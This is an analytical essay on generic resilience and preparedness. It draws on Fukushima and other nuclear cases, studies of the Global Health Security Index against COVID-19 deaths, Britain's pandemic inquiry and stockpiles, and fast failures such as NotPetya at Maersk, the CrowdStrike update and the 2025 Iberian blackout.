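The number of suppliers is a poor measure of how independent their AI models are. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that companies train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on the same base models and test against the same benchmarks. An electricity company that buys AI from two suppliers may therefore have less of a backup than its contracts suggest. It would learn more about the models' independence by testing both on its own difficult cases.

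### Thirteen generators at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 emergency diesel generators for its six reactors, and 12 of them were ready on 11 March 2011. That afternoon, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so they still needed cooling. The generators started within about a minute (National Research Council, *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, 2014), so redundancy worked as intended against the earthquake.

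The tsunami arrived 41 minutes after the earthquake. INPO's *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident* (2011), published by an American nuclear industry body, estimates that it was 14 to 15 metres high. The plant's design allowed for 5.7 metres, and the ground at Units 1 to 4 was only 10 metres above sea level. Soon only one of the 12 generators was still supplying power. The same wave had defeated the others in several ways:

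- Most of the generators used seawater for cooling and stood in basements. The wave flooded some of them and wrecked the shoreline pumps that supplied the cooling water.
- Units 2 and 4 each had an air-cooled generator at ground level, which needed no seawater. But the switchgear that connected these generators to the reactors' equipment was in flooded rooms.
- Unit 6 had an air-cooled generator above the water, and its switchgear still worked.

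Japan's Ministry of the Environment reports that every unit at Fukushima Daiichi except Unit 6 lost all AC power. By five the next morning, workers had connected Unit 5 to Unit 6's surviving generator with a cable laid overnight. Units 5 and 6 avoided fuel damage, while the fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. The generator does not fully explain this difference, because Units 5 and 6 had already been shut down for months and produced much less heat.

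More generators in the same basements at Fukushima would have made no difference. The air-cooled generators at Units 2 and 4 show that diversity in one component is not enough either. A backup also depends on everything that connects it to the equipment it serves, and these connections were in the path of the same tsunami.

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine is a more encouraging case. Since 2022, fighting has repeatedly cut it off from the grid, once for about a month in autumn 2025, and diesel generators have kept its cooling pumps running. Its reactors were shut down by then and needed relatively little cooling. Still, ordinary redundancy coped with a cause that the plant's designers probably did not have in mind, because the damage did not reach the generators.

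### Procedures that start from symptoms

The nuclear industry has also developed a way of responding to accidents that doesn't depend on knowing their cause. Before 1979, operators were expected to identify an accident, such as a broken steam pipe, and then follow the procedure for it. This approach failed at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the operators concluded from their instruments that the system held too much water. They cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the reactor core melted.

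The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required plants to improve their procedures, and the industry adopted ones that start from symptoms. Operators check a short list of safety functions: whether the reaction has stopped, whether water covers the core, whether heat has a way out, and whether the containment building is intact. If one of these functions is in danger, the procedure tells them how to restore it, whether or not they know the cause. Once they have diagnosed the accident, they can use procedures specific to it.

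These reactor procedures are probably the clearest practical example of cause-independent response. They work because engineers can list nearly everything a reactor needs to stay safe, even though they cannot list every way it might go wrong. Nobody has a comparable list for a whole society. There is also little direct evidence that the procedures help. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but training, equipment and regulation all changed in the same period, so the record cannot isolate the effect of the procedures.

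The method assumes that operators can see the symptoms, and that assumption failed at Fukushima. The plant had procedures based on the reactor's state and others based on events. The National Research Council recounts that the operators read both by torchlight but could apply neither directly, because both assumed working instruments and controls. At Unit 1 the operators at first believed that a cooling system was running when it had stopped. They restored some readings by wiring vehicle batteries to the instruments.

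### Portable equipment after Fukushima

In March 2012, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare for an external event that cuts all AC power to every reactor on a site at once. The order did not specify the event. The industry responded with FLEX, a stock of portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables, along with plans for using them. Batteries and other installed equipment keep the reactors cool while staff bring out the portable equipment. Two national depots, near Memphis and Phoenix, can then send more, which they aim to deliver within 24 hours.

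In the formula, FLEX is meant to lower *β* rather than add another unit of the same kind. The machines are stored away from the systems they back up, so a fire or flood in a switchgear room does not reach them. Each site keeps one more set than it has reactors, in buildings strong enough to withstand local hazards or far enough apart that one event should not destroy them all. But FLEX depends on staff being able to move and connect the machines. At Fukushima, debris blocked the roads on the site, and explosions and radiation later drove workers back.

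At Fukushima, workers used fire engines to pump water into the reactors, which was not in the plant's accident procedures. They got water flowing again, but only after fuel had begun to melt. This suggests that simple portable equipment can supply cooling water, and that having it ready beforehand could prevent a meltdown rather than only limit it.

No American plant is known to have needed FLEX to prevent a meltdown, so its record consists mostly of drills, inspections and use during maintenance. One of the closest calls came in August 2020, when a violent windstorm cut the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa off from the grid. The storm also washed debris into the water supply that cooled the plant's emergency equipment, and operators had to bypass a clogged strainer. FLEX exists for events like this, in which the grid is lost and the backup is threatened too, but the diesel generators kept running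 and FLEX remained in reserve. The event therefore did not test whether staff could have set it up in time.

### Five design principles

In *Threat-agnostic resilience* (2025), Trump, Mitoulis and colleagues try to turn such lessons into general rules for infrastructure, proposing five characteristics that should help a system keep working whatever the threat. They support these with examples and sketched recovery curves rather than experiments, but other evidence bears on some of the five.

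| Principle | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Duplicate components or routes | Tested: software experiments and operating records show a real benefit, limited by shared causes |
| Diversity | Components that do the job in different ways | Tested: mixing AI models helps, but much less than independence would |
| Distributedness | Functions spread over many places, with no single centre | Operating records: the location of Unit 6's generator helped to save it |
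| Modularity | Separable parts that staff can isolate, replace or recombine | Mostly argued from examples |
| Plasticity | The ability to change structure or behaviour during a disruption | Mostly argued: improvised repairs at Fukushima are suggestive |

The principles can conflict, as Trump and colleagues acknowledge. A very diverse system is harder to build from interchangeable modules because its parts do not fit together. Modularity and plasticity also conflicted at Fukushima. Separation between units limits the spread of damage, but a new connection between Units 5 and 6 restored power to Unit 5.

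The proposed measurements are less convincing than the principles, because they count components and don't account for what those components have in common. One is the redundancy ratio, the share of a system's components that are spare. Fukushima had at least two generators per reactor and would have scored well on it. The other, for diversity, is an index borrowed from ecology that rises with the number of different types and how evenly they are represented. The 48 programs written by AI agents came from several companies and were in three languages, so they would score well on this index, yet many contained the same geometry mistake.

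Trump and colleagues concede that duplication does not guarantee protection against failures the duplicates share, and that measures of plasticity are hard to validate without extensive simulation or real performance data. They recommend stress tests in which planners disable parts of a simulated system and see what still works. These tests would be a better guide than any index if they also disabled several parts at once.

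### Can redundancy make a system less safe?

The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that an extra layer of protection can backfire in several ways. He describes them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and in a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites.

An added component can start an accident. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Similarly, at Fukushima's Unit 1, the cooling system's fail-safe logic closed its valves when power was lost, which shut off cooling just when the reactor needed it.

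People can also become less careful when they know others are checking, as when each of several guards assumes another has locked the gate. Backups can also lead people to take greater risks, which is called risk compensation. The space shuttle *Challenger* had two rubber seals in each critical booster joint, and the backup seal reassured managers who approved a launch in unusually cold weather in 1986. The cold stiffened both seals, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

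Sagan's point about guards applies especially to adversarial hazards. Extra guards help against outsiders but make it more likely that at least one guard is a traitor. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, a team of ten has almost a 10% chance of including at least one. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her. A measure can thus have positive coverage against one hazard and negative coverage against another.

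Knight and Leveson mention in a footnote that voting doesn't help if the individual units are too unreliable. For example, if three independent units are each wrong 60% of the time, their majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

The main reply comes from Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers who study organisations with unusually good safety records. They found that people with overlapping duties on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control watched one another's work and caught mistakes. On this view, redundancy among people works if the organisation trains constantly and encourages everyone to report problems. Sagan answers that a good record may reflect luck and unreported near misses. Both sides can be right, because neither the carriers nor the nuclear weapons command is a random sample of organisations.

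Sagan's argument is strongest for systems that already have several backups, as the common-cause formula helps to show. With the 5% share of common causes used earlier, adding a second generator to a single one cuts the chance of total failure by about 9 in 1,000, while adding a fourth to three cuts it by less than 1 in a million. An extra generator can also start a fire on any day, even when the grid is working. A small fire risk could therefore outweigh the benefit of the fourth generator, but the risk needed to outweigh the benefit of the second is about 10,000 times larger.

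## COVID-19 as a test of general preparedness

Nobody can stage a pandemic to test a country's preparedness, but COVID-19 came close to such a test. In October 2019, about two months before the first reported cases, two American organisations published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their capacity to deal with outbreaks. Researchers have since compared these scores with COVID-19 deaths, and their results depend heavily on how they count the deaths and which differences between countries they adjust for.

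### What the index scored

The index comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) lists its six categories: prevention of outbreaks, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and overall vulnerability to biological threats. The last category, called "risk environment", includes government effectiveness, social inequality and the quality of infrastructure.

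Scores run from 0 to 100 and are based on publicly available information, such as whether a country has a national plan for health emergencies. The index covers biological threats in general, so it measures something close to generic preparedness, but only for one class of hazard.

The average country scored about 40 in 2019. The United States came first with 83.5, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Two years later, the United States had the highest death toll in the world, at more than 700,000 (Patel and Sridhar 2021, *Toward better pandemic preparedness*). The United Kingdom had seven times the 20,000 deaths that its chief scientific adviser had called a "good outcome" in March 2020. New Zealand, which had ranked 35th, had one of the world's lowest death rates.

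### Early studies found no benefit

In one of the first statistical comparisons, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found that index scores did not correlate with how fast countries detected the virus or how many people died. The same was true of scores on the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment run by the World Health Organization (WHO). Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) reported that the index did not predict how well the mostly rich countries of the OECD responded. In several other studies, countries with higher scores had more deaths.

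Timing is part of the explanation. Goldschmidt (2022) followed the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom during the pandemic. Early on, the correlation between index score and deaths per head was +0.52, meaning that countries rated as better prepared tended to have more deaths per head. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. The virus had reached well-connected western European countries first, and some lower-scoring countries further east had their worst waves later.

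*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2022) is the most thorough of the sceptical studies. It covers 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021 and analyses infections per head and deaths per infection separately. This makes sense because different preparations affect each one. Contact tracing, for example, prevents infections, while intensive care prevents deaths among the infected.

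The researchers first estimated what each country's two rates would have been if it had been average on factors that governments cannot easily change. For infections, these included season, altitude, population density and income. For deaths per infection, they included age, which alone accounted for 47% of the variation between countries. The researchers then compared the adjusted rates with measures of preparedness, health care, government and society. Neither the index nor the WHO evaluation had a meaningful association with either rate, though Joseph Dieleman, one of the researchers, told Devex that they had tried hard to find one.

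Trust was a better predictor. Countries had fewer infections if more of their people told pollsters that "most people can be trusted" and if more had confidence in the government. Trust in other people accounted for 16.5% of the variation in infections and trust in government for 7.4%. If the relationship is causal, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in government about 13%. Among middle- and high-income countries, those with more trust of either kind also had higher vaccination rates.

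The 40% figure is hard to interpret because trust between people is closely related to low inequality and low corruption, and the study tested each factor separately, so its results don't show which of them reduced infections. It is also unclear how another country could reach Denmark's level of trust. But trust is one of the more generic assets a country can have, because a population that follows health advice would help against many hazards.

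The study's method may also have understated any benefit of preparedness. The researchers removed the effect of national income from the infection and death rates but not from the index scores. Because rich countries tend to have high scores, this adjustment would also have removed part of any benefit from preparedness. If scores and income had a correlation of 0.7, for example, a real effect would shrink by about half. The infection figures are also uncertain. The estimate for Afghanistan is 988 infections per 1,000 people, with a plausible range from 507 to 1,111.

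### How the adjustments changed the answer

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion about 183 countries. It made three changes to the simple comparison of scores with reported deaths.

The first was to use excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. Reported COVID-19 deaths depend on testing and record-keeping, which are better in countries with high scores. Some countries with weak systems recorded only 1 or 2% of their COVID-19 deaths, which made them look successful.

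The second was to allow for age. Ledesma and colleagues divided each country's excess deaths by the number expected if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate for that age. Suppose, for example, that the American rate is 100 deaths per 100,000 for people under 65 and 1,300 for everyone older. Expected deaths would then be 340 per 100,000 in a country where 20% of people are in the older group, and 136 in one where 3% are. If the older country has 250 excess deaths per 100,000 and the younger one has 200, the older country has the higher death rate but did much better for its age, with a ratio of 0.74 against 1.47.

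This adjustment changed the correlation between index score and excess deaths from +0.11 to −0.39. The third change, adjusting for income, weakened the association but did not remove it. With income included, a score 5 points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a worldwide average ratio of 1.79.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a later paper from the same group, shows the separate effects of the first two changes after adjusting for income. The table gives the change in a country's death rate, 300 days after its first case, associated with a 10-point higher index score.

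| Death rate used | Change in death rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for missing deaths | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Corrected for missing deaths and for age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no change |

The corrections are reasonable, and the early studies were wrong to treat reported deaths as a fair comparison. But the new association disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced their excess death estimates, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, with those of the WHO or *The Economist*. Many countries do not record every death, so all three organisations use models to fill the gaps, and whether the association holds depends on whose model is right.

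Bollyky's group objected in 2024 that the analysis had not properly accounted for income. In their reply, Ledesma and colleagues (2024) reported a revised model in which a higher overall score still predicted fewer deaths, but the scores for prevention, response and the health system no longer did so reliably. Some of Ledesma's co-authors had helped create the index, which is a reason to want independent confirmation of the result.

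The parts of the index most strongly associated with lower death ratios were the least specific to pandemics. In the 2023 study, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the age-adjusted death ratio. The correlation was −0.27 for emergency planning and only −0.12 for exercising the plans, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. Well-governed countries seem to have had an advantage, but the study offers much less support for any particular preparation.

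### Islands, income and later years

Two later studies compare more similar countries. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, public health researchers in New Zealand, analysed 47 islands separately from 142 other countries and territories, using the 2019 index scores and allowing for income and corruption. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people in 2020 and 2021, compared with 193 elsewhere. Among the islands, index scores were unrelated to excess deaths. Elsewhere, a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 could expect about 27 fewer if its score were 10 points higher.

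Many islands did well because they closed their borders early, which the index hardly measures. This helps to explain New Zealand's success, but being an island was not enough for the United Kingdom, which the study also counts as one.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, are more sceptical. They followed 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all 59, higher index scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but there was little sign of an effect in later years. When they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the association was not statistically significant in most years. They think the index mostly measures how developed a country is.

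That may be too pessimistic. Splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves few in each, with less variation in their scores, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Two categories, risk environment and early detection of outbreaks, still predicted fewer deaths in 2021. The detection result is more useful to planners because detection is a specific capacity that a government can buy.

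Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025) avoid some of these problems by studying changes within 191 countries over time instead of comparing countries at one moment. They found that routine childhood vaccination held up better during the pandemic where health security capacity was greater. Keeping ordinary services running is a large part of resilience in the wide sense, and COVID-19 death counts do not measure it.

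Preparedness most likely helped somewhat outside the islands, but less than being an island, having a young population or being well governed. A correlation of −0.39 means that the scores account for about 15% of the variation between countries. Preparedness was not randomly assigned, so part of that 15% may reflect other advantages.

The test was also narrow. Every country faced the same virus in the same few years, so the results might be different for a disease that mainly killed children or spread through water. COVID-19 cannot show whether the same capacities would help after a cyberattack or a failed harvest. Because the index draws on public documents, governments may score well for plans that exist only on paper. *Pandemic Preparedness*, a review of national plans in the Americas, cites earlier studies of Ghana and of Europe that found mismatches between countries' plans and their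 capacities.

### Britain's plan for influenza

The United Kingdom, which ranked second in 2019, is the best-documented case of such a mismatch. A public inquiry under the former judge Heather Hallett published its first report on 18 July 2024. More than 235,000 people had died with COVID-19 by the end of 2023, and Hallett concluded that better preparation might have avoided some of the harm to people and some of the financial cost, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

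The central finding was that the country had prepared for the "wrong pandemic". The Independent reported that officials had planned only for an influenza pandemic and had not considered other pathogens such as coronaviruses. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was based on the assumption that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading. It therefore focused on treating the sick and coping with the deaths until a vaccine arrived.

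When COVID-19 arrived, Britain had no system ready for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and had planned little for quarantine, for protecting the most vulnerable or for the effects of closing schools and businesses. Its large stock of influenza antivirals was no use against the coronavirus. In 2016 health officials had held an exercise on MERS, a coronavirus disease, which raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment, but the lessons did not change the national strategy.

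The inquiry also blamed the organisation of emergency planning, including the number of institutions and structures involved (summarised in NHS Providers, 2024). According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's own summary of the report, expert advice suffered from "groupthink", the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way.

Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, made ten recommendations. They include:

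- a single ministerial committee for civil emergencies in each of the four UK governments, supported by a single group of senior officials
- risk assessment that considers a range of scenarios instead of one "reasonable worst case"
- a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published results
- outside experts, known as red teams, to challenge plans and advice
- an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness and report on it.

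### Was the plan too specific, or only called generic?

One reading of this failure is that Britain needed more generic capacity. The health service entered the pandemic with few beds, high occupancy and many staff vacancies, according to The Irish Times' *UK’s NHS ‘teetered on brink of collapse’ during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* (2026). Spare beds and staff would have helped against any virus, as would laboratories able to produce tests for any new pathogen.

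The case can also be read as a warning about generic plans. In 2011 the health department claimed that officials could adapt its influenza strategy to other infectious diseases, including SARS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. Nobody had checked this properly, and only some parts of the strategy carried over to COVID-19. Ministers turned a draft law for an influenza pandemic into the Coronavirus Act within weeks, and some of the stored masks were useful. The rest of the strategy depended on the speed of influenza, and the coronavirus was somewhat slower.

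The two readings agree about Britain's past mistakes but differ on whether a new plan for "all pandemics" would avoid them. South Korea's experience suggests that it could. After a MERS outbreak in 2015, the country changed its law to let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and it approved its first COVID-19 test in early February 2020. MERS prompted the change, but fast approval works for almost any pathogen. Planning from one scenario is therefore not a mistake if planners ask which other hazards each measure would cover.

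### What the government has changed

The British government has since replaced the 2011 strategy. The UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* describes plans for a draft "All Pandemic Hazards Bill", which would give ministers legal options for a range of pathogens. A set of prepared measures for protecting communities will accompany the bill. The government will also stockpile testing materials and set up services for mass testing and contact tracing, both of which were among the main gaps in 2020. In autumn 2025 every government department took part in Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history.

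These changes answer the main criticism, that planners considered only influenza, but it is less certain that they will last. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* notes that many countries held pandemic exercises before 2020 but did not follow them up with equipment or staff, and that some cut their budgets after a few years of adequate funding. Scotland already shows small signs of this. The inquiry wanted a ministerial committee that meets regularly, but the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) progress report records that its pandemic oversight group received a written update in early 2026 "in lieu of a meeting", with no date set for the next meeting.

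In a YouGov poll of 1,006 NHS staff, reported in IBTimes UK's *Why the UK is Now Less Equipped for a Pandemic*, 69% were not confident that the UK could deal with another pandemic. Their opinion is good evidence about staffing on their own wards, but weak evidence about stockpiles or laboratories they never see.

### Stockpiles of protective equipment

Masks, gloves and gowns protect staff from many infections, including ones not yet identified, so they seem ideal as generic supplies. Britain had a national stockpile of them in 2020, but the inquiry found that there was still too little protective equipment at the start of the pandemic, according to The Irish Times. The stockpile had three problems, all likely to affect any similar reserve.

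One problem is that stockpiled equipment expires. The elastic in masks weakens and seals deteriorate, usually after about five years, so a stockpile that is bought once and never renewed eventually becomes unusable. Some British masks had passed their original expiry date by 2020, and officials had extended their life after testing them. Governments also fail to replace what they use. The United States gave out about 85 million respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them by 2020.

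A stockpile may also hold the wrong equipment for the hazard. Britain had chosen its stock for influenza. Advisers recommended adding gowns in 2019, but the stockpile had none when the pandemic began. The right mask also depends on how a disease spreads. The inquiry found that early British guidance on infection control wrongly assumed that COVID-19 spread by physical contact and not through the air. A surgical mask protects much less well against an airborne virus than a tight-fitting respirator does. A stockpile that covers more pathogens therefore has to include the more expensive equipment. The government now promises "a variety of products and sizes".

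Finally, in a pandemic everyone needs the same things at the same time. In March 2020 hospitals had few neighbours to borrow from, and several countries banned exports. Britain's National Audit Office calculated that the protective equipment the government bought for £12.5 billion between February and July 2020 would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* (2026), the inquiry's later report on procurement criticised the waste of billions of pounds on protective equipment and called for a pool of officials trained in emergency buying.

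That fivefold price rise gives a rough test of whether a stockpile pays for itself. If an item lasts five years, buying it early saves money on average when the chance of needing it in a pandemic within that time is above 20%, which corresponds to about one pandemic every 23 years. The calculation leaves out storage costs, which make stockpiling less attractive. It also leaves out the infections prevented by having equipment on the first day, which probably matter much more.

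A government can lower the cost of a reserve by sending older stock to hospitals before it expires and replacing it with new. Hospitals can absorb only part of a reserve this way, because a pandemic requires far more than they use in a normal year. Reusable respirators can also stretch a reserve, since staff can clean them and wear them for months with new filters. Each one can replace a large number of disposable masks, so hospitals that already own them have less need to compete for supplies when the whole world is buying.

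## Records of fast failures: detection and response against the clock

In early 2020, COVID-19 cases doubled roughly every three days where the virus spread uncontrolled. A government that responded a week late faced a much larger outbreak, but testing, tracing and distancing could still reduce it. Malware and grid failures can spread thousands of times faster, too fast for many generic measures to take effect before the damage is done.

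### What a delay costs

Suppose the damage from a hazard doubles at regular intervals until somebody contains it. Between the start and containment it grows by a factor of

2^(delay ÷ doubling time).

The delay includes noticing the hazard, deciding what to do and doing it. The table compares three doubling times. Its last column shows how long the hazard takes to spread from one person or machine to 8 million.

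| Doubling time | Growth over a 12-day delay | Growth over a 6-day delay | Time to reach 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 16-fold | 4-fold | 69 days |
| 1 day | 4,096-fold | 64-fold | 23 days |
| 3 hours | 96 doublings | 48 doublings | under 3 days |

Ninety-six doublings would multiply the damage by a number with 29 digits, so the hazard would have reached everything it could long before the twelfth day. Cutting the delay to six days would make no difference. The formula ignores that real growth slows as a hazard runs out of people or machines to affect, but a response that takes 12 days would still come too late to contain a hazard that finishes spreading in three.

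Against the fastest hazards, only measures already in place help, such as an offline copy of the data or a generator that starts by itself. Preparation can also slow the hazard's growth. Because only the ratio of delay to doubling time matters in the formula, a measure that makes the hazard take twice as long to double helps as much as one that halves the delay.

### NotPetya at Maersk, 2017

On 27 June 2017 the malware NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military for it. NotPetya moved through networks without anyone having to open a file, and Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that it had brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. Staff at the Danish shipping company Maersk took more than two hours to disconnect the company's global network, which was far too slow to save it.

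The malware reached Maersk's ports and offices in over 120 countries, according to the *UK Impact Report* by Deloitte, whose consultants helped with the recovery. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017) reported that ships kept sailing but the affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days. The company's Los Angeles terminal stayed closed until 1 July. Employees improvised ways to get goods moving again. Business was back to normal after about two weeks.

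Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that check who may log on to a network, and it could not rebuild its network without one. The controllers copied their data to one another, which protected the company if a few failed, but it had no separate backup in case a shared cause, as in the common-cause formula, made them all fail together. The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History* reports that the only intact controller was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline just before the attack. According to Greenberg, the Ghana office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so staff carried it to Britain by plane.

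That copy would have been of little use without people to work from it. Deloitte's team alone grew to more than 130 people, who worked in shifts around the clock. Maersk's chairman said in 2018 that the company had reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days.

### The CrowdStrike update, 2024

The security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Windows customers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, as its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later. By then more than 8 million Windows systems had started to crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

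The CrowdStrike failure had no doubling time because a single source sent the fault to every connected customer at once. CrowdStrike found and corrected the mistake quickly by most standards, but many of the crashed computers did not stay running long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. More than 97% of the company's Windows sensors were back online by 24 July, and CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports about 99% on 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation.

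Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file, and CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that they kept working. Windows computers that were switched off for those 78 minutes were also unaffected. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of its customers and watched for an hour, the update would probably have crashed tens of thousands of machines instead of millions. The company now releases updates of this type in stages.

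### The Iberian blackout, 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 was faster still. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) reconstructs the collapse second by second. It is the work of an official panel of 49 experts, mostly from grid operators and regulators, set up by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because the voltage was too high, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. The grid lost another 727 megawatts near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and then 928 megawatts across several provinces within about two seconds. Each disconnection raised the voltage further, which triggered more disconnections. The whole grid had collapsed by 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the transformer disconnected.

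Mainland Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and mainland Portugal lost 5,900, all the power each was using at the time, according to Digital Substation. The panel found a combination of causes. Safety margins were thin, many generators did too little to control voltage, and some disconnected earlier than the rules allowed.

Spain has devices called shunt reactors that lower voltage, and about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. The rest could have helped, but operators had to switch it on by hand, which took longer than the collapse. The panel wants this switching automated.

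The automatic defences were fast enough but designed for a different problem. When a grid has too little generation, its frequency drops, and an automatic scheme cuts off customers to restore the balance. The scheme worked as designed, but it could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. Cutting off customers may even have made the cascade worse, since lightly loaded lines tend to push voltage up. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* also reports that the panel simulated extra inertia, meaning more heavy rotating machinery whose momentum slows changes in frequency. Extra inertia is a generic buffer against many grid faults, but it would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. More capacity for controlling voltage could have prevented the cascade.

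#### The restart

Spain had outside help within minutes. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, records that the substation at Hernani, near the French border, was live again at 12:43. The link to Morocco followed at 13:04. Several Spanish hydroelectric stations also made a black start, starting up without power from the grid. Portugal had no live neighbour to draw power from and had to begin with black starts at two power stations. The timeline in ENTSO-E (2025) shows that these succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after failed attempts. Portugal's restoration sped up when a line from Spain came back at 18:36.

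Carbon Brief noted that by 22:00, 421 of Spain's 680 substations were working and supplying 43% of expected demand. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. Several Spanish regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, failed to restart by themselves and had to wait for power from their neighbours.

Spain's nuclear plants coped with the loss of outside power. *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026), by Spain's nuclear regulator, CSN, describes how the four operating reactors shut down automatically and diesel generators took over at all seven units. One generator at the Trillo plant failed to start, and a reserve took its place. Outside power returned after 5 to 15 hours. But the regulator found that the procedures for restoring that power assumed a local outage with a working grid around it, and operators had to repeat many steps.

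Voice communication also failed at some local distributors and power stations, which slowed the restart, although the grid operators' own systems kept working. The panel recommends at least 24 hours of communication that does not depend on public networks, and realistic black-start tests every three years.

### Protection by accident and by design

In all three cases the damage took far less time than the recovery.

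| Event | Time to do most of the damage | Time to recover | Where recovery began |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya at Maersk | Hours at most | About two weeks | A server that a power cut had protected |
| CrowdStrike update | 78 minutes | Five days for 97% of machines, ten for 99% | Technicians repairing machines by hand |
| Iberian blackout | 27 seconds | Under 12 hours in Portugal, about 15 in Spain | Foreign power lines and hydroelectric stations |

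The blackout was the fastest failure and had the shortest recovery, so speed alone does not determine how long a crisis lasts. The blackout left most of the equipment intact, and the grid operators had planned for a restart, though not one this large. At Maersk, the malware had wiped the computers.

Maersk's rescue was less lucky than it sounds. If each of 150 servers independently has a 1% chance of being offline at any moment, the chance that at least one is offline is 78%. A company spread over many countries therefore gets some protection without planning it. But nobody at Maersk could have known beforehand that the company had this protection, and if the chance per server is 0.1%, the figure drops to 14%. A copy deliberately kept disconnected would have given near-certain protection at little cost, as long as staff updated it and the malware was not already in it.

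Designed protection can be weak against failures its designers did not have in mind. The diesel generators at the Spanish plants start when the voltage or frequency of the plant's own supply falls too low, whatever the reason. Load shedding also responds to a symptom, but it is the right remedy for only one of the faults that can cause that symptom. The generators were the more cause-independent measure because they replace the power the plant has lost, and the plant needs that power whatever caused the loss.

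Spain's quick start also depended on France having power. *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, from heise online, counts the automatic disconnection of the links between France and Spain among the things that went well, because the rest of Europe kept its electricity and could send some back. If the whole continent had lost power, every country would have had to restart from its own black-start stations, as Portugal did, and some of those stations would probably have failed at the first attempt. None of the three cases involved an opponent who kept attacking during the recovery. An attacker who wanted to prolong a blackout could target the few stations able to restart the grid.

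### Detecting a pathogen that nobody is looking for

Epidemics are slow enough for early warning to matter, but most laboratory tests are designed to detect one known pathogen. A standard PCR test copies a chosen stretch of genetic material, so a laboratory has to know a pathogen's sequence before it can test for it, which is why no laboratory could have tested for COVID-19 in autumn 2019.

Metagenomic sequencing avoids this by reading whatever genetic material is in a sample. Technicians extract the DNA or RNA from sewage or a patient's swab and read millions or billions of short fragments at random. Software then sets aside the fragments that come from humans or harmless bacteria and compares the rest with databases of known organisms. A new virus may show up because it resembles a known family. Analysts can also look for a sequence whose share keeps growing each week, or for combinations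 of genes that do not normally occur in nature. The method works only if the agent has genetic material and reaches the place where samples are taken, so it would miss a chemical toxin.

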